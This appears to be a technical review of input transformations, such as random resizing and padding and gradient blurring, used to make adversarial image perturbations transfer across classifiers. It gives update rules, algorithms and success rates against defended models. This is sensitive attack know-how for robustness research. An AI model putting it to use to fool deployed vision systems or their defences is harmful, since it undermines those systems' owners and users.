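# Input transformations for transferable adversarial examples: resizing, translation, scaling, mixing and frequency changes

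## How transfer attacks work and why they overfit the surrogate

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the photo dataset used in most work in this field, has 1,000 classes. An attacker can often make the classifier give a wrong answer by slightly changing a picture's pixel values in a direction computed to cause the error, and the result is called an adversarial example if a person doesn't notice the change.

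In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute this to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by εmn. Each input changes by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, which is about 268,000 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

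An adversarial example, an image altered to mislead one network, often also misleads networks with a different architecture or different training data. Transfer attacks rely on this. The attacker computes the perturbation (the change to the pixels) on a surrogate model they have access to, then submits the altered image to a target model whose internals they cannot see.

Perturbations made this way tend to overfit the surrogate. Input transformations are one way to reduce this overfitting. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on a transformed copy of the image, such as a resized, shifted or darkened one. The final adversarial image is the original, untransformed image plus the perturbation. Random resizing and padding, from 2018, was the first such method.

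### What the attacker knows and may change

The attacker has full access to the surrogate, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients on it, but has no access to the target model and cannot even send it a trial image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transfer attacks from two other attacks on unseen models, which search for a perturbation using the target model's output scores or its predicted labels.

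A budget ε caps the change to any pixel value. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, write the condition as

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where x is the clean image, x^adv the adversarial one, and the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Tramèr and colleagues concede that resisting such changes is not the end goal of secure machine learning. The cap is a convention, but comparisons have to hold it fixed: Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that transfer rises as ε grows.

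The usual attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success, and its success rate is the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder.

### Three update rules

Write f for the surrogate, y for the true label of x, and J(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that is large when the surrogate gives the true label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ records how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

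$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method follows from treating the loss as linear near the input x. Under this approximation, a perturbation changes the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of the change to each pixel times the loss gradient at that pixel. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

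The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Starting from x₀ = x,

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y))\}.$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Clip moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. A common setting is ten steps with α = ε/10.

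Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their rule, MI-FGSM, is the base to which most input transformations are now attached:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

The accumulated gradient g starts at zero, and μ is the decay factor. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Raw gradients vary in size between steps, and dividing by this sum puts them on one scale. With μ = 0 the rule reduces to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, roughly the best value for transfer in the tests of Dong and colleagues, g is the sum of all normalised gradients so far.

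### The evidence of overfitting

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, ran all three rules on the classifier Inception-v3 with a budget of 15. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that every tested network classifies correctly, so the attack caused every error. The table gives the rules' success rates in per cent.

| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
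|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 27.5 |

Going from one step to many raises the success rate by 35 points on the surrogate but lowers it by almost 9 on Inception-v4. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed the same inverse relation two years earlier and suggested, without pursuing it, that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network. Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps from one to ten at a fixed perturbation budget of 16. As the steps increased, I-FGSM's success rate against other models fell gradually, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

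Newer measurements show the same pattern. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM succeeds on 49.2% of images against the surrogate and 54.6% against VGG-16, which the attack did not use. I-FGSM succeeds on 99.6% against the surrogate but only 36.5% against VGG-16.

An attack that works better on one network can work worse on others. Dong and colleagues argue that networks for the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, and that each also has small, irregular regions where it misclassifies. I-FGSM greedily follows the local gradient and easily ends in such a region, where other networks still classify correctly. MI-FGSM adds momentum to steady the path, and its successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM.

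They also mention that steadier steps may simply produce a larger total perturbation within the same cap. FGSM's perturbation is also larger, because it moves practically every pixel by the full budget, whereas I-FGSM may push a pixel up in one step and down in the next. Size probably explains part of the gap in transfer. But it can't explain the surrogate column, where I-FGSM does far better than FGSM with a perturbation that is no larger. That advantage has to come from details of Inception-v3 that the other networks don't share.

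### The perturbation as something trained

Dong and colleagues proposed treating the creation of an adversarial example as a kind of training. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) spelled out the analogy. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, because the optimisation adjusts it. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target model to the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation, and running I-FGSM on a single surrogate is like training for a long time on a single example.

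More surrogates help, as they should if they are analogous to more training data. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, I-FGSM succeeds against Inception-v3 on 35.8% of images when computed on Inception-v4, 37.8% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 26.7% on ResNet-152. It succeeds on 72.1% when computed on all three at once by averaging their raw class scores. Adding momentum, which is analogous to using a better training algorithm, raises this to 87.9%.

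Training many good surrogates takes a lot of compute, however. Lin and colleagues proposed a substitute that they called model augmentation. If a transformation T leaves the loss of the surrogate f roughly unchanged, then applying T before f gives another working classifier, f(T(x)), with no extra training. These derived models all share the weights of f, so they add less variety than separately trained models would, just as flipped and cropped copies of a training photo add less variety than new photos. Flipping and cropping still reduce overfitting in ordinary training, and Xie and colleagues cite this as their inspiration.

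### The template

A survey by Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, puts the aim of the whole family into one formula. In the notation used above it reads

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_T\, J(f(T(x+\delta)), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where δ is the perturbation and the symbol E with subscript T means the average over random draws of the transformation T. Methods differ in what T does and in how many draws they make. One step runs like this:

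1. Draw n transformations, T₁ to Tₙ.
2. Apply each to the current adversarial image x_t, classify the result with the surrogate, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x_t.
3. Average the n gradients: $\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_t} J(f(T_i(x_t)), y)$.
4. Put this average in place of the single gradient in the MI-FGSM rule, take the sign step and clip.

In the second item, backpropagation through the surrogate first yields a gradient for the pixels of the transformed image, but the attacker needs one for the pixels of x_t, the image that will eventually be submitted. To get it, the attacker applies the chain rule and multiplies the first gradient by the transposed matrix of derivatives of T. This passes each entry back to the pixels of x_t from which the corresponding transformed pixel was computed.

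If T halves all pixel values, backpropagating through T halves the gradient. If T shifts the image three pixels to the right, backpropagation shifts the gradient three pixels to the left. If T enlarges the image and pads it with a black border, the gradient at each original pixel combines the gradients of all the enlarged pixels it contributed to, and the gradients on the border are discarded. All n gradients therefore lie on the same pixel grid and can be averaged. T must be differentiable, and each step requires n gradient computations, so a ten-step attack with five copies needs fifty instead of ten.

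*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) had earlier introduced this averaging, under the name expectation over transformation, to make adversarial examples that keep working in the physical world, where camera angle and lighting vary. The method assumes full access to the classifier. At each step it samples changes such as rotation, lighting and camera noise, and differentiates through them, even through the rendering of a 3D object. Of 100 photos of an adversarial 3D-printed turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class, and 2 as a turtle.

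Xie and colleagues list three differences between their method and that of Athalye and colleagues: they attack unseen models, they aim to reduce overfitting rather than to make examples survive transformations, and they use one random draw per step without averaging. Many later methods do average over several copies, so the last difference has faded. The two lines of work still test their examples differently. Athalye and colleagues transform the finished example and show it to the network they attacked, whereas transfer attacks are tested on a different network without transforming the finished image. Success on the first test doesn't guarantee success on the second.

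### Defended models

Undefended models are classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Most papers also test on defended models, and the types of defense vary considerably.

Adversarial training trains a model to classify adversarial images correctly, using images generated against that model during training. In its strict form, it seeks the weights that minimise the highest loss any perturbation within the budget can cause. Early versions for ImageNet used one-step attacks to save time. Tramèr and colleagues found that this could distort the loss surface near each image, so that one-step attacks computed on the model became weak while perturbations from other models still caused errors.

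Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial images made in advance on other, fixed models, so that the model being trained cannot influence their strength. Three public networks trained this way were the standard defended targets for years, although the method was designed to withstand transferred perturbations and is a weaker defence than strict adversarial training.

Another group of defences cleans the input before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes a denoising network trained to minimise the difference between the classifier's outputs on the clean and denoised images. A denoiser trained only to match the clean image's pixels leaves small traces of the perturbation, which the classifier's later layers amplify into errors. Cruder methods compress the image as a JPEG or randomly resize and pad it.

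Diffusion purification is a recent way to clean adversarial images that takes much more computation. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add a measured amount of random noise to the image, then remove it by running an image-generating diffusion model in reverse. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognisable.

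Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if the perturbation's Euclidean length is below a certain radius. The largest radius in their ImageNet results is 3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by the full budget of 16 out of 255 has a length of about 24 on that scale, so the proof does not cover the attacks discussed here, and any resistance smoothed models have to them must be measured by experiment.

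### What a success rate counts

Classifiers also misclassify some clean images, and a success rate computed over all images counts those errors as successes. These errors can make up a large share of the successes against defended models. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, for example, have clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%, depending on the noise level, so an attack that left every image unchanged would have a success rate between 33% and 56%.

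Wang and colleagues measure success as the share of all adversarial images that the model misclassifies. Against their adversarially trained model, FGSM scores 40.0%, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%, although the three attacks differ by up to 21 points on VGG-16. Because the three scores are so close, the model would probably misclassify most of that 40% without any attack.

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 over two sets of images, and the choice of set changed the gap between the attacks considerably. Over all images, FGSM caused 45% errors and I-FGSM 42%. Over only the images that the surrogate classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, FGSM caused 47% and I-FGSM 33%. A variant that steers toward the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability caused 27% errors over all images and 9% over the smaller set. Gu and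 colleagues similarly define their "fooling rate" as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target model.

Xie and colleagues and Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing images that the tested models already classify correctly. When a paper doesn't do this, the difference between two attacks' scores on the same target model is more informative than either score alone. That difference is still too small, because neither attack can gain a further success from an image the model already misclassifies.

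## Random resizing and padding

Diverse inputs (DI) is an input transformation that enlarges the image slightly and shifts it. Xie and colleagues set it up for networks that take 299-pixel images, such as Inception-v3. One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. With probability p, transform the current image as described below. Otherwise use it unchanged.
2. To transform it, draw a whole number s between 299 and 329 and enlarge the image to s by s pixels.
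3. Place the enlarged image at a random position in a frame of 330 by 330 pixels and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
4. Compute the loss gradient on the result, carry it back to the original pixels, and take the usual I-FGSM or MI-FGSM step.

Setting p = 0 recovers the plain attack. The image grows by at most 10% and moves by at most 31 pixels, and a person would hardly notice the changes apart from the border. The surrogate classifies the 330-pixel frame directly, since convolutional networks can usually accept images slightly larger than those they were trained on.

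The number of possible views is easy to count. An image of side s leaves 330 − s spare rows, so its top edge can sit at 331 − s different heights, and its left edge has the same number of options. That makes (331 − s)² positions for each size, and over all sizes

$$\sum_{s=299}^{329}(331-s)^2 = 32^2 + 31^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 11{,}439.$$

This figure overstates the variety, because many of the views differ only by a one-pixel shift. Some views are also more likely than others. Each size has the same probability, but size 299 has 1,024 possible positions and size 329 has only 4, so any single view at size 329 comes up 256 times as often as any single view at size 299. One attack with 18 steps and p = 0.5 uses only about nine views.

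Xie and colleagues' released code differs from this description in small ways. The random draw excludes the last possible offset, which leaves 10,416 views. The code makes one draw for a whole batch of ten images, so either all ten get the same view or all ten stay unchanged. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the border of zeros is mid-grey, not black. The code enlarges images by copying the nearest pixel. Going from 299 to 320 pixels duplicates 21 rows and 21 columns, and during backpropagation each original pixel receives the summed gradients of its one, two or four copies.

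### From defence to attack

The same operation had started out as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) placed random resizing and padding in front of a classifier at test time, without retraining it. They resized each image to a side of 299 to 330 pixels and padded it to 331, which gives 12,528 possible views by the same count. On 5,000 test images that the networks had classified correctly, the extra layers lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 100% to 97.3%.

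Two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%. Random resizing and padding raised accuracy on the same adversarial images to 98.3% and 96.9%, respectively. For FGSM with a budget of 10, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to iterative attacks overfitting to the network's parameters, so that a small resize breaks the structure of the perturbation. That is probably part of the reason, but DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Their images therefore tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push them back, so the comparison with FGSM doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

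If resizing makes an adversarial image harmless, the resized image is a hard example for the attacker. Xie and colleagues reasoned that hard examples would be useful for crafting attacks, as they are in ordinary training. The defence paper had also said that the strongest attack would have to defeat all 12,528 views at once, and had dismissed this as computationally impossible. DI instead uses one random view per step, and the perturbation accumulates over the steps.

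### Results from a single surrogate

The main experiment used the same 5,000 images and budget of 15 as the comparison of update rules above, with steps of size 1 and p = 0.5. Xie and colleagues attacked four undefended networks in turn and tested each set of images on seven, including the three public networks from ensemble adversarial training. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates in per cent were:

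| Tested on | I-FGSM | I-FGSM + DI | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM + DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 63.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 11.6 | 27.8 | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 47.9 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, first version | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, second version | 2.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
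| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

DI alone raises the success rate on Inception-v4 about as much as momentum alone. Using both gives a success rate of 63.9%, so their improvements at least partly add up. The success rate on the surrogate, Inception-v3, doesn't change, so DI leads the attack to a different perturbation that is just as effective on that model.

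The choice of surrogate matters as much as the transformation. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, adding DI to MI-FGSM raises the success rate from 50.1% to 78.9% against Inception-v3, and from 18.2% to 35.2% against the first of the adversarially trained networks.

DI alone is weak against those defended networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, plain one-step FGSM scores 8.0%, 7.5% and 3.6% on the three networks, higher than I-FGSM with DI on each. DI clearly outperforms FGSM there only when combined with momentum.

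DI can also improve attacks that don't use the sign of the gradient. In a smaller test on 1,000 images, Xie and colleagues added it to the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adversarial examples generated on Inception-v3 then fooled Inception-v4 16.8% of the time, up from 5.7%.

They also tried rotation and flipping in place of resizing and padding, and reported in a footnote that resizing and padding transferred best. They gave no figures, so readers can't check the experiment behind this choice from the paper.

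### How often to transform

To choose p, Xie and colleagues attacked six networks at once, tested on the seventh, and varied p from 0 to 1. As p rose, success increased on the held-out network and fell on the six surrogates. Even a small p brought a large part of the gain and reduced success on the surrogates only slightly. With Inception-v3 held out, raising p from 0 to 0.5 increased I-FGSM's success on it from 43.7% to 69.9% and lowered success on the surrogates from 96.6% to 88.9%.

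Success on the surrogates drops because at p = 1 no gradient comes from the untransformed image, which is the one the attacker will submit. Xie and colleagues recommend p = 1 when the target model is unlike any known network, and a moderate value when the attack also has to work on known ones. They used 0.4 in their test against entries from a 2017 attack-and-defence competition. An attacker who only wants transfer doesn't need success on the surrogate, so the customary 0.5 looks like a compromise for evaluations that score both transfer and surrogate success.

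A newer sweep in *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) supports this for ordinary surrogates. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on four networks of other architectures was 31.2% at p = 0, 45.3% at p = 0.5, 48.2% at p = 0.8 and 49.2% at p = 1. Most of the gain comes by p = 0.5, but success keeps rising up to p = 1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel images, the gain with a ResNet-18 surrogate instead peaked at 3.9 points at p = 0.4 and shrank to 0.5 by p = 1. With adversarially trained surrogates, transfer falls as p rises.

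Dong and colleagues found that, without DI, I-FGSM's perturbations transferred worse with more steps. With DI, Xie and colleagues found that success on the held-out networks kept rising from 15 steps to 31. This would be expected if the changing views keep the attack from overfitting to one network, though these runs used six surrogates at once, which also works against overfitting. With momentum added, extra steps still helped against undefended networks but no longer against adversarially trained ones.

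Taking smaller steps, and proportionally more of them, raised success on the surrogates. It made no difference to the transfer of DI without momentum and improved it somewhat with momentum. An attacker using a high p can therefore regain some of the lost success on the surrogates by spending more computation on smaller steps.

### Larger frames, and several at once

The surrogate limits the frame to 330 pixels. A much larger picture would differ too much from the images it was trained on, and its output would change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs*, avoided this limit by shrinking the padded frame back to 299 pixels before classification. Their method, called resized diverse inputs, also drops p, so every step uses a transformed image.

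The final shrinking turns the method from a slight enlargement into a reduction, often a strong one. With a frame of 500 pixels, the image first grows to a random side between 299 and 500 pixels, and then the whole frame shrinks by a factor of 299/500. The surrogate therefore receives a picture with a side between 179 and 299 pixels, surrounded by a border.

Zou and colleagues wanted larger frames because of TI, an attack that blurs the gradient with a fixed kernel before each step. They noticed that gradients computed through DI contain horizontal and vertical stripes of zeros, and that larger frames produce more stripes. Such stripes appear when resizing skips whole rows and columns, because a pixel that never reaches the surrogate has no effect on the loss. A striped picture stays recognisable after blurring that would wash out an ordinary one, so they believe the stripes protect information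 in the gradient that TI would otherwise destroy.

Their measurements are consistent with the idea that the two methods should be combined. Without TI, success on six other networks fell as the frame grew from 320 to 500 pixels, with or without momentum. With TI, it rose over most of that range. But a larger frame brings stronger shrinking as well as more stripes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two, so attributing the effect to the stripes is still a guess.

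When both methods used TI and momentum, resized diverse inputs beat ordinary DI by 0.8 to 13.7 points in all 24 pairings of four surrogates and six defended models. But when Zou and colleagues attacked all four surrogates together, the two methods were within two points of each other on every defended model, and ordinary DI was slightly ahead on two.

Their second variant, the diversity ensemble method (DEM), uses several frames in each step. It passes the current image through resized diverse inputs with frames of 340, 380, 420, 460 and 500 pixels and averages the five sets of raw class scores:

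$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l(T(x, S_k)), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

where l stands for the surrogate's class scores, S_k for the size of the k-th frame and w_k for its weight. The attack then computes one loss from the averaged scores and one gradient from that loss.

Wang and colleagues describe DEM as an average of gradients, which differs slightly from averaging the scores before computing the loss. If each view has its own loss, a view that the surrogate still classifies correctly with near certainty yields a gradient close to zero, so the views it already gets wrong dominate the average. Averaging the scores first avoids this because all five views then share the same error signal at the output.

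In attacks from Inception-v3 on the first of its adversarially trained versions, again with TI and momentum, the success rate was 46.6% with DI, 59.1% with resized diverse inputs and 70.1% with DEM. DEM needs about five times the computation per step, so a fairer comparison is with an attack that uses five copies of the image with reduced pixel values at each step. That attack reached 48.4%. With four surrogates, DEM reached 91.2% on the same defended model, against 85.0% for resized diverse inputs. In the 2026 benchmark, several later methods that also use multiple copies fail to beat DEM.

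### Shrinking instead of enlarging

Much current work on DI departs from the operation that Xie and colleagues described. Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, has a "resize rate" with a default of 0.9. Jiang and Chen, who used the library for their main experiments, describe the operation as shrinking the image to a fraction of its side length and padding it back to its original size. This conveniently keeps the surrogate's input at its usual size, but the image loses some detail, whereas the method of Xie and colleagues only adds pixels.

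The library also defaults to a budget of 8 and ten steps of size 2, where the paper used a budget of 15 and steps of size 1. It keeps p = 0.5 for DI. Its version of TI also applies DI unless the settings are changed, with p = 0.5 by default and 0.7 in the documentation's usage example. The main results table of Jiang and Chen uses p = 1.

These details change the results. Jiang and Chen compared a shrinking version of DI (rate 0.9) with an enlarging version (rate 1.1) on the same images, surrogates and target models. DI does harm on adversarially trained surrogates, where the average loss was 9.1 points with shrinking and 14.2 points with enlarging. The confidence intervals did not overlap.

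Differences between libraries can be larger still, even without a transformation. MI-FGSM examples made on one adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested on Swin-B, a transformer image classifier, scored 68.6% in Torchattacks and 42.2% in another library, TransferAttack. Jiang and Chen attribute this to different step counts, step sizes and preprocessing, and advise comparing only differences measured within one set-up.

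Even that may not be enough. Their own tables show DI adding 13.2 points to transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to Swin-B in the Torchattacks runs and 0.2 in the TransferAttack runs. Wang and colleagues, who maintain TransferAttack, measured a gain of 17.2 points from a ResNet-50 to a Swin model. A result labeled "DI" is therefore hard to interpret without the resize rate, p, the number of steps and the image size. When a new method beats DI by a few points, the first thing to check is which version of DI it was compared with.

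## Blurring the gradient to imitate shifted images

The translation-invariant attack (TI) blurs the gradient before each step. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) derived the blur in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* as a substitute for averaging gradients over many shifted copies of the image, which needs more computation. They wanted to fool defended models, against which momentum and DI had low success rates.

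Dong and colleagues started from heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a classifier's decision. Undefended networks produced similar maps, while four defended models produced different ones. They attributed this to the defended models' different training data, or to the cleaning of the input before classification. A perturbation computed from a single image depends closely on the regions the surrogate uses most, so it may fail on a model that relies on other regions. They therefore looked for a perturbation that would still work when the image was shifted by a few pixels.

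The heat maps only loosely motivate this. The shifts in TI are at most 10 pixels, about 3% of the width of a 299-pixel image. If one model recognises a dog by its ears and another by its muzzle, the two regions can be much farther apart than that.

### From hundreds of gradients to one

Let T with subscripts i and j stand for shifting the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other. The attack maximises a weighted sum of the losses over all shifts of up to k pixels:

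$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J(f(T_{ij}(x^{adv})), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Larger shifts get smaller weights w because the attacker will submit the unshifted image. Computing the sum directly requires (2k+1)² gradients per step. For k = 7, the value used for most of the paper's results, that is 225 gradients per step, or 2,250 for a ten-step attack.

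The shortcut reduces this to one gradient per step. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of whatever image z the surrogate receives. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(f(T_{ij}(x)), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \nabla_x J(f(T_{ij}(x)), y).$$

By the chain rule, each of these is the gradient at the shifted image, shifted back:

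$$\nabla_x J(f(T_{ij}(x)), y) = T_{-i,-j}\big(g(T_{ij}(x))\big).$$

Up to this point the derivation is exact, apart from pixels that a shift pushes out of the frame. Dong and colleagues then assume that a slightly shifted image has nearly the same gradient as the original:

$$g(T_{ij}(x)) \approx g(x).$$

With this assumption, every term in the sum is a shifted copy of the same gradient, and adding up shifted copies with fixed weights is a convolution:

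$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}(g(x)) = W * g(x), \qquad W_{ij} = w_{-i,-j}.$$

W is the kernel, a (2k+1) × (2k+1) grid of weights that add up to 1. The convolution replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of the entries around it, which is how photo software blurs a picture. In MI-FGSM, the blurred gradient replaces the ordinary one before normalisation.

Blurring the gradient adds one small convolution per step. Dong and colleagues say they chose shifts over rotation or scaling because shifts allow this shortcut.

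### The problem with the derivation

The assumption sounds like a consequence of shift invariance, the property that a classifier recognises an object wherever it appears. In fact the two conflict. Suppose that a classifier were exactly shift-invariant, so that its loss was the same for an image and for every shifted copy. Differentiating both sides of that equality gives

$$T_{-i,-j}\big(g(T_{ij}(x))\big) = g(x).$$

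For a perfectly shift-invariant classifier, the gradient moves with the image. If an object moves three pixels to the right, so do the pixels to which the loss is sensitive. Shifting each gradient back returns the original gradient, so the full sum over shifted images would average identical gradients and produce no blur.

A row of six pixels shows the difference. Suppose its gradient is (0, 0, 4, −4, 0, 0), and the average uses weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for a one-pixel shift left, no shift and a one-pixel shift right. When the image moves one pixel to the right, an invariant classifier's gradient becomes (0, 0, 0, 4, −4, 0). Moving that gradient back restores the original. The same happens for a shift to the left, so the average is also the original gradient.

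Under TI's assumption the gradient stays where it was while the image moves. "Moving it back" then displaces it, and the average becomes

$$\tfrac14(0,4,-4,0,0,0)+\tfrac12(0,0,4,-4,0,0)+\tfrac14(0,0,0,4,-4,0)=(0,1,1,-1,-1,0).$$

The blur comes entirely from the assumption. Invariance and the assumption could both hold only if the gradient had the same value at every pixel.

Dong and colleagues tested shift invariance by moving 1,000 images by −10 to 10 pixels along each axis, feeding them to four undefended networks, and averaging the loss over the images at each of the 441 positions. The resulting surfaces were generally smooth, and they concluded that a shifted image is almost the same input as the original. But they measured the loss, while the assumption concerns the gradient. A shift-invariant classifier would produce a flat loss surface, yet the assumption fails for such a classifier.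 Averaging over 1,000 images can also hide large changes in the loss of individual images.

Real networks are only roughly invariant to shifts, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, so gradients computed at shifted images and moved back would differ from one another. Their exact average would cancel details that change from shift to shift and keep those that stay with the object, however fine they are. A blur removes fine detail of both kinds. The paper doesn't compare the blur with the exact average, or with a sample of it, so its experiments can't show whether imitating shifts contributes to TI's success.

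Attackers can also shift the image itself instead of blurring the gradient, though this can take more computation. DI already moves the image a little when it pads it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, also start from shift invariance, but they shrink the image, place it at random positions in a padded frame, sometimes flip it, and mix parts of the image into itself. At each step, they compute a separate gradient for each of 20 transformed copies.

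### TI as a low-pass filter

TI is easier to understand as a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual variation across the image and weakens rapid variation. For example, the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) turns a gradient that alternates from pixel to pixel, (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), into (1/4, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1/4). Each interior entry becomes zero because half its value is cancelled by a quarter of each neighbour's. The two end entries are only partly cancelled because each has one neighbour.

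More generally, this kernel multiplies a wave that repeats every p pixels by

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi}{p}\right).$$

A wave that repeats every two pixels disappears, one that repeats every four keeps half its height, and one that repeats every eight keeps 85%.

The sign step that follows discards the gradient's magnitude, so weakening a fine pattern changes the result only where a coarser pattern then determines the sign. In the six-pixel example, the original gradient changes two neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, while the blurred gradient changes four, two up and two down. The sign step also turns gradual slopes back into abrupt jumps, so the perturbation consists of larger patches with sharp edges and still contains some high frequencies.

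Researchers blurred the gradient to change its frequency content before TI was introduced. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) reports that Sharma and other colleagues won a 2018 attack competition by applying a Gaussian filter to the gradient at every step. This is the same operation as TI with a Gaussian kernel, but it was not motivated by shifted images.

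Their own paper examined why such attacks work. One possible reason was that any restriction on the perturbation helps by leaving the attack fewer numbers to adjust. To test this, they used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. They ran MI-FGSM with the perturbation limited to the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band, or a random selection. In one setting, each version kept 128² of the 299² components, about 18%.

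The low-frequency version outperformed the other three throughout. All four had the same number of components, so restricting that number can't alone explain the difference. Smoothing the perturbation with an ordinary spatial filter gave much the same results as the low-frequency version. The advantage over unrestricted attacks appeared only on defended models. Sharma and colleagues filtered the perturbation itself, whereas TI filters the gradient before the sign step, so the evidence for TI is indirect. It still supports the low-pass explanation better than the flat loss surfaces support the shift explanation.

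### Three kernels and an inconsistent width

Dong and colleagues considered three kernels. The uniform kernel gives every shift the same weight, 1/(2k+1)². The linear kernel decreases steadily from the centre, and the Gaussian kernel follows a bell curve:

$$W^{lin}_{ij} \propto \left(1-\frac{|i|}{k+1}\right)\left(1-\frac{|j|}{k+1}\right), \qquad W^{gauss}_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

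The symbol ∝ means that the weights are then divided by their sum, and σ, the standard deviation, sets the width of the bell curve. The paper gives σ = k/√3 and states that this makes the kernel's radius 3σ, but a radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3. For a 15 by 15 kernel, k is 7, so the paper's formula gives a σ of 4.04 pixels instead of 2.33, and the kernel ends at 1.73σ.

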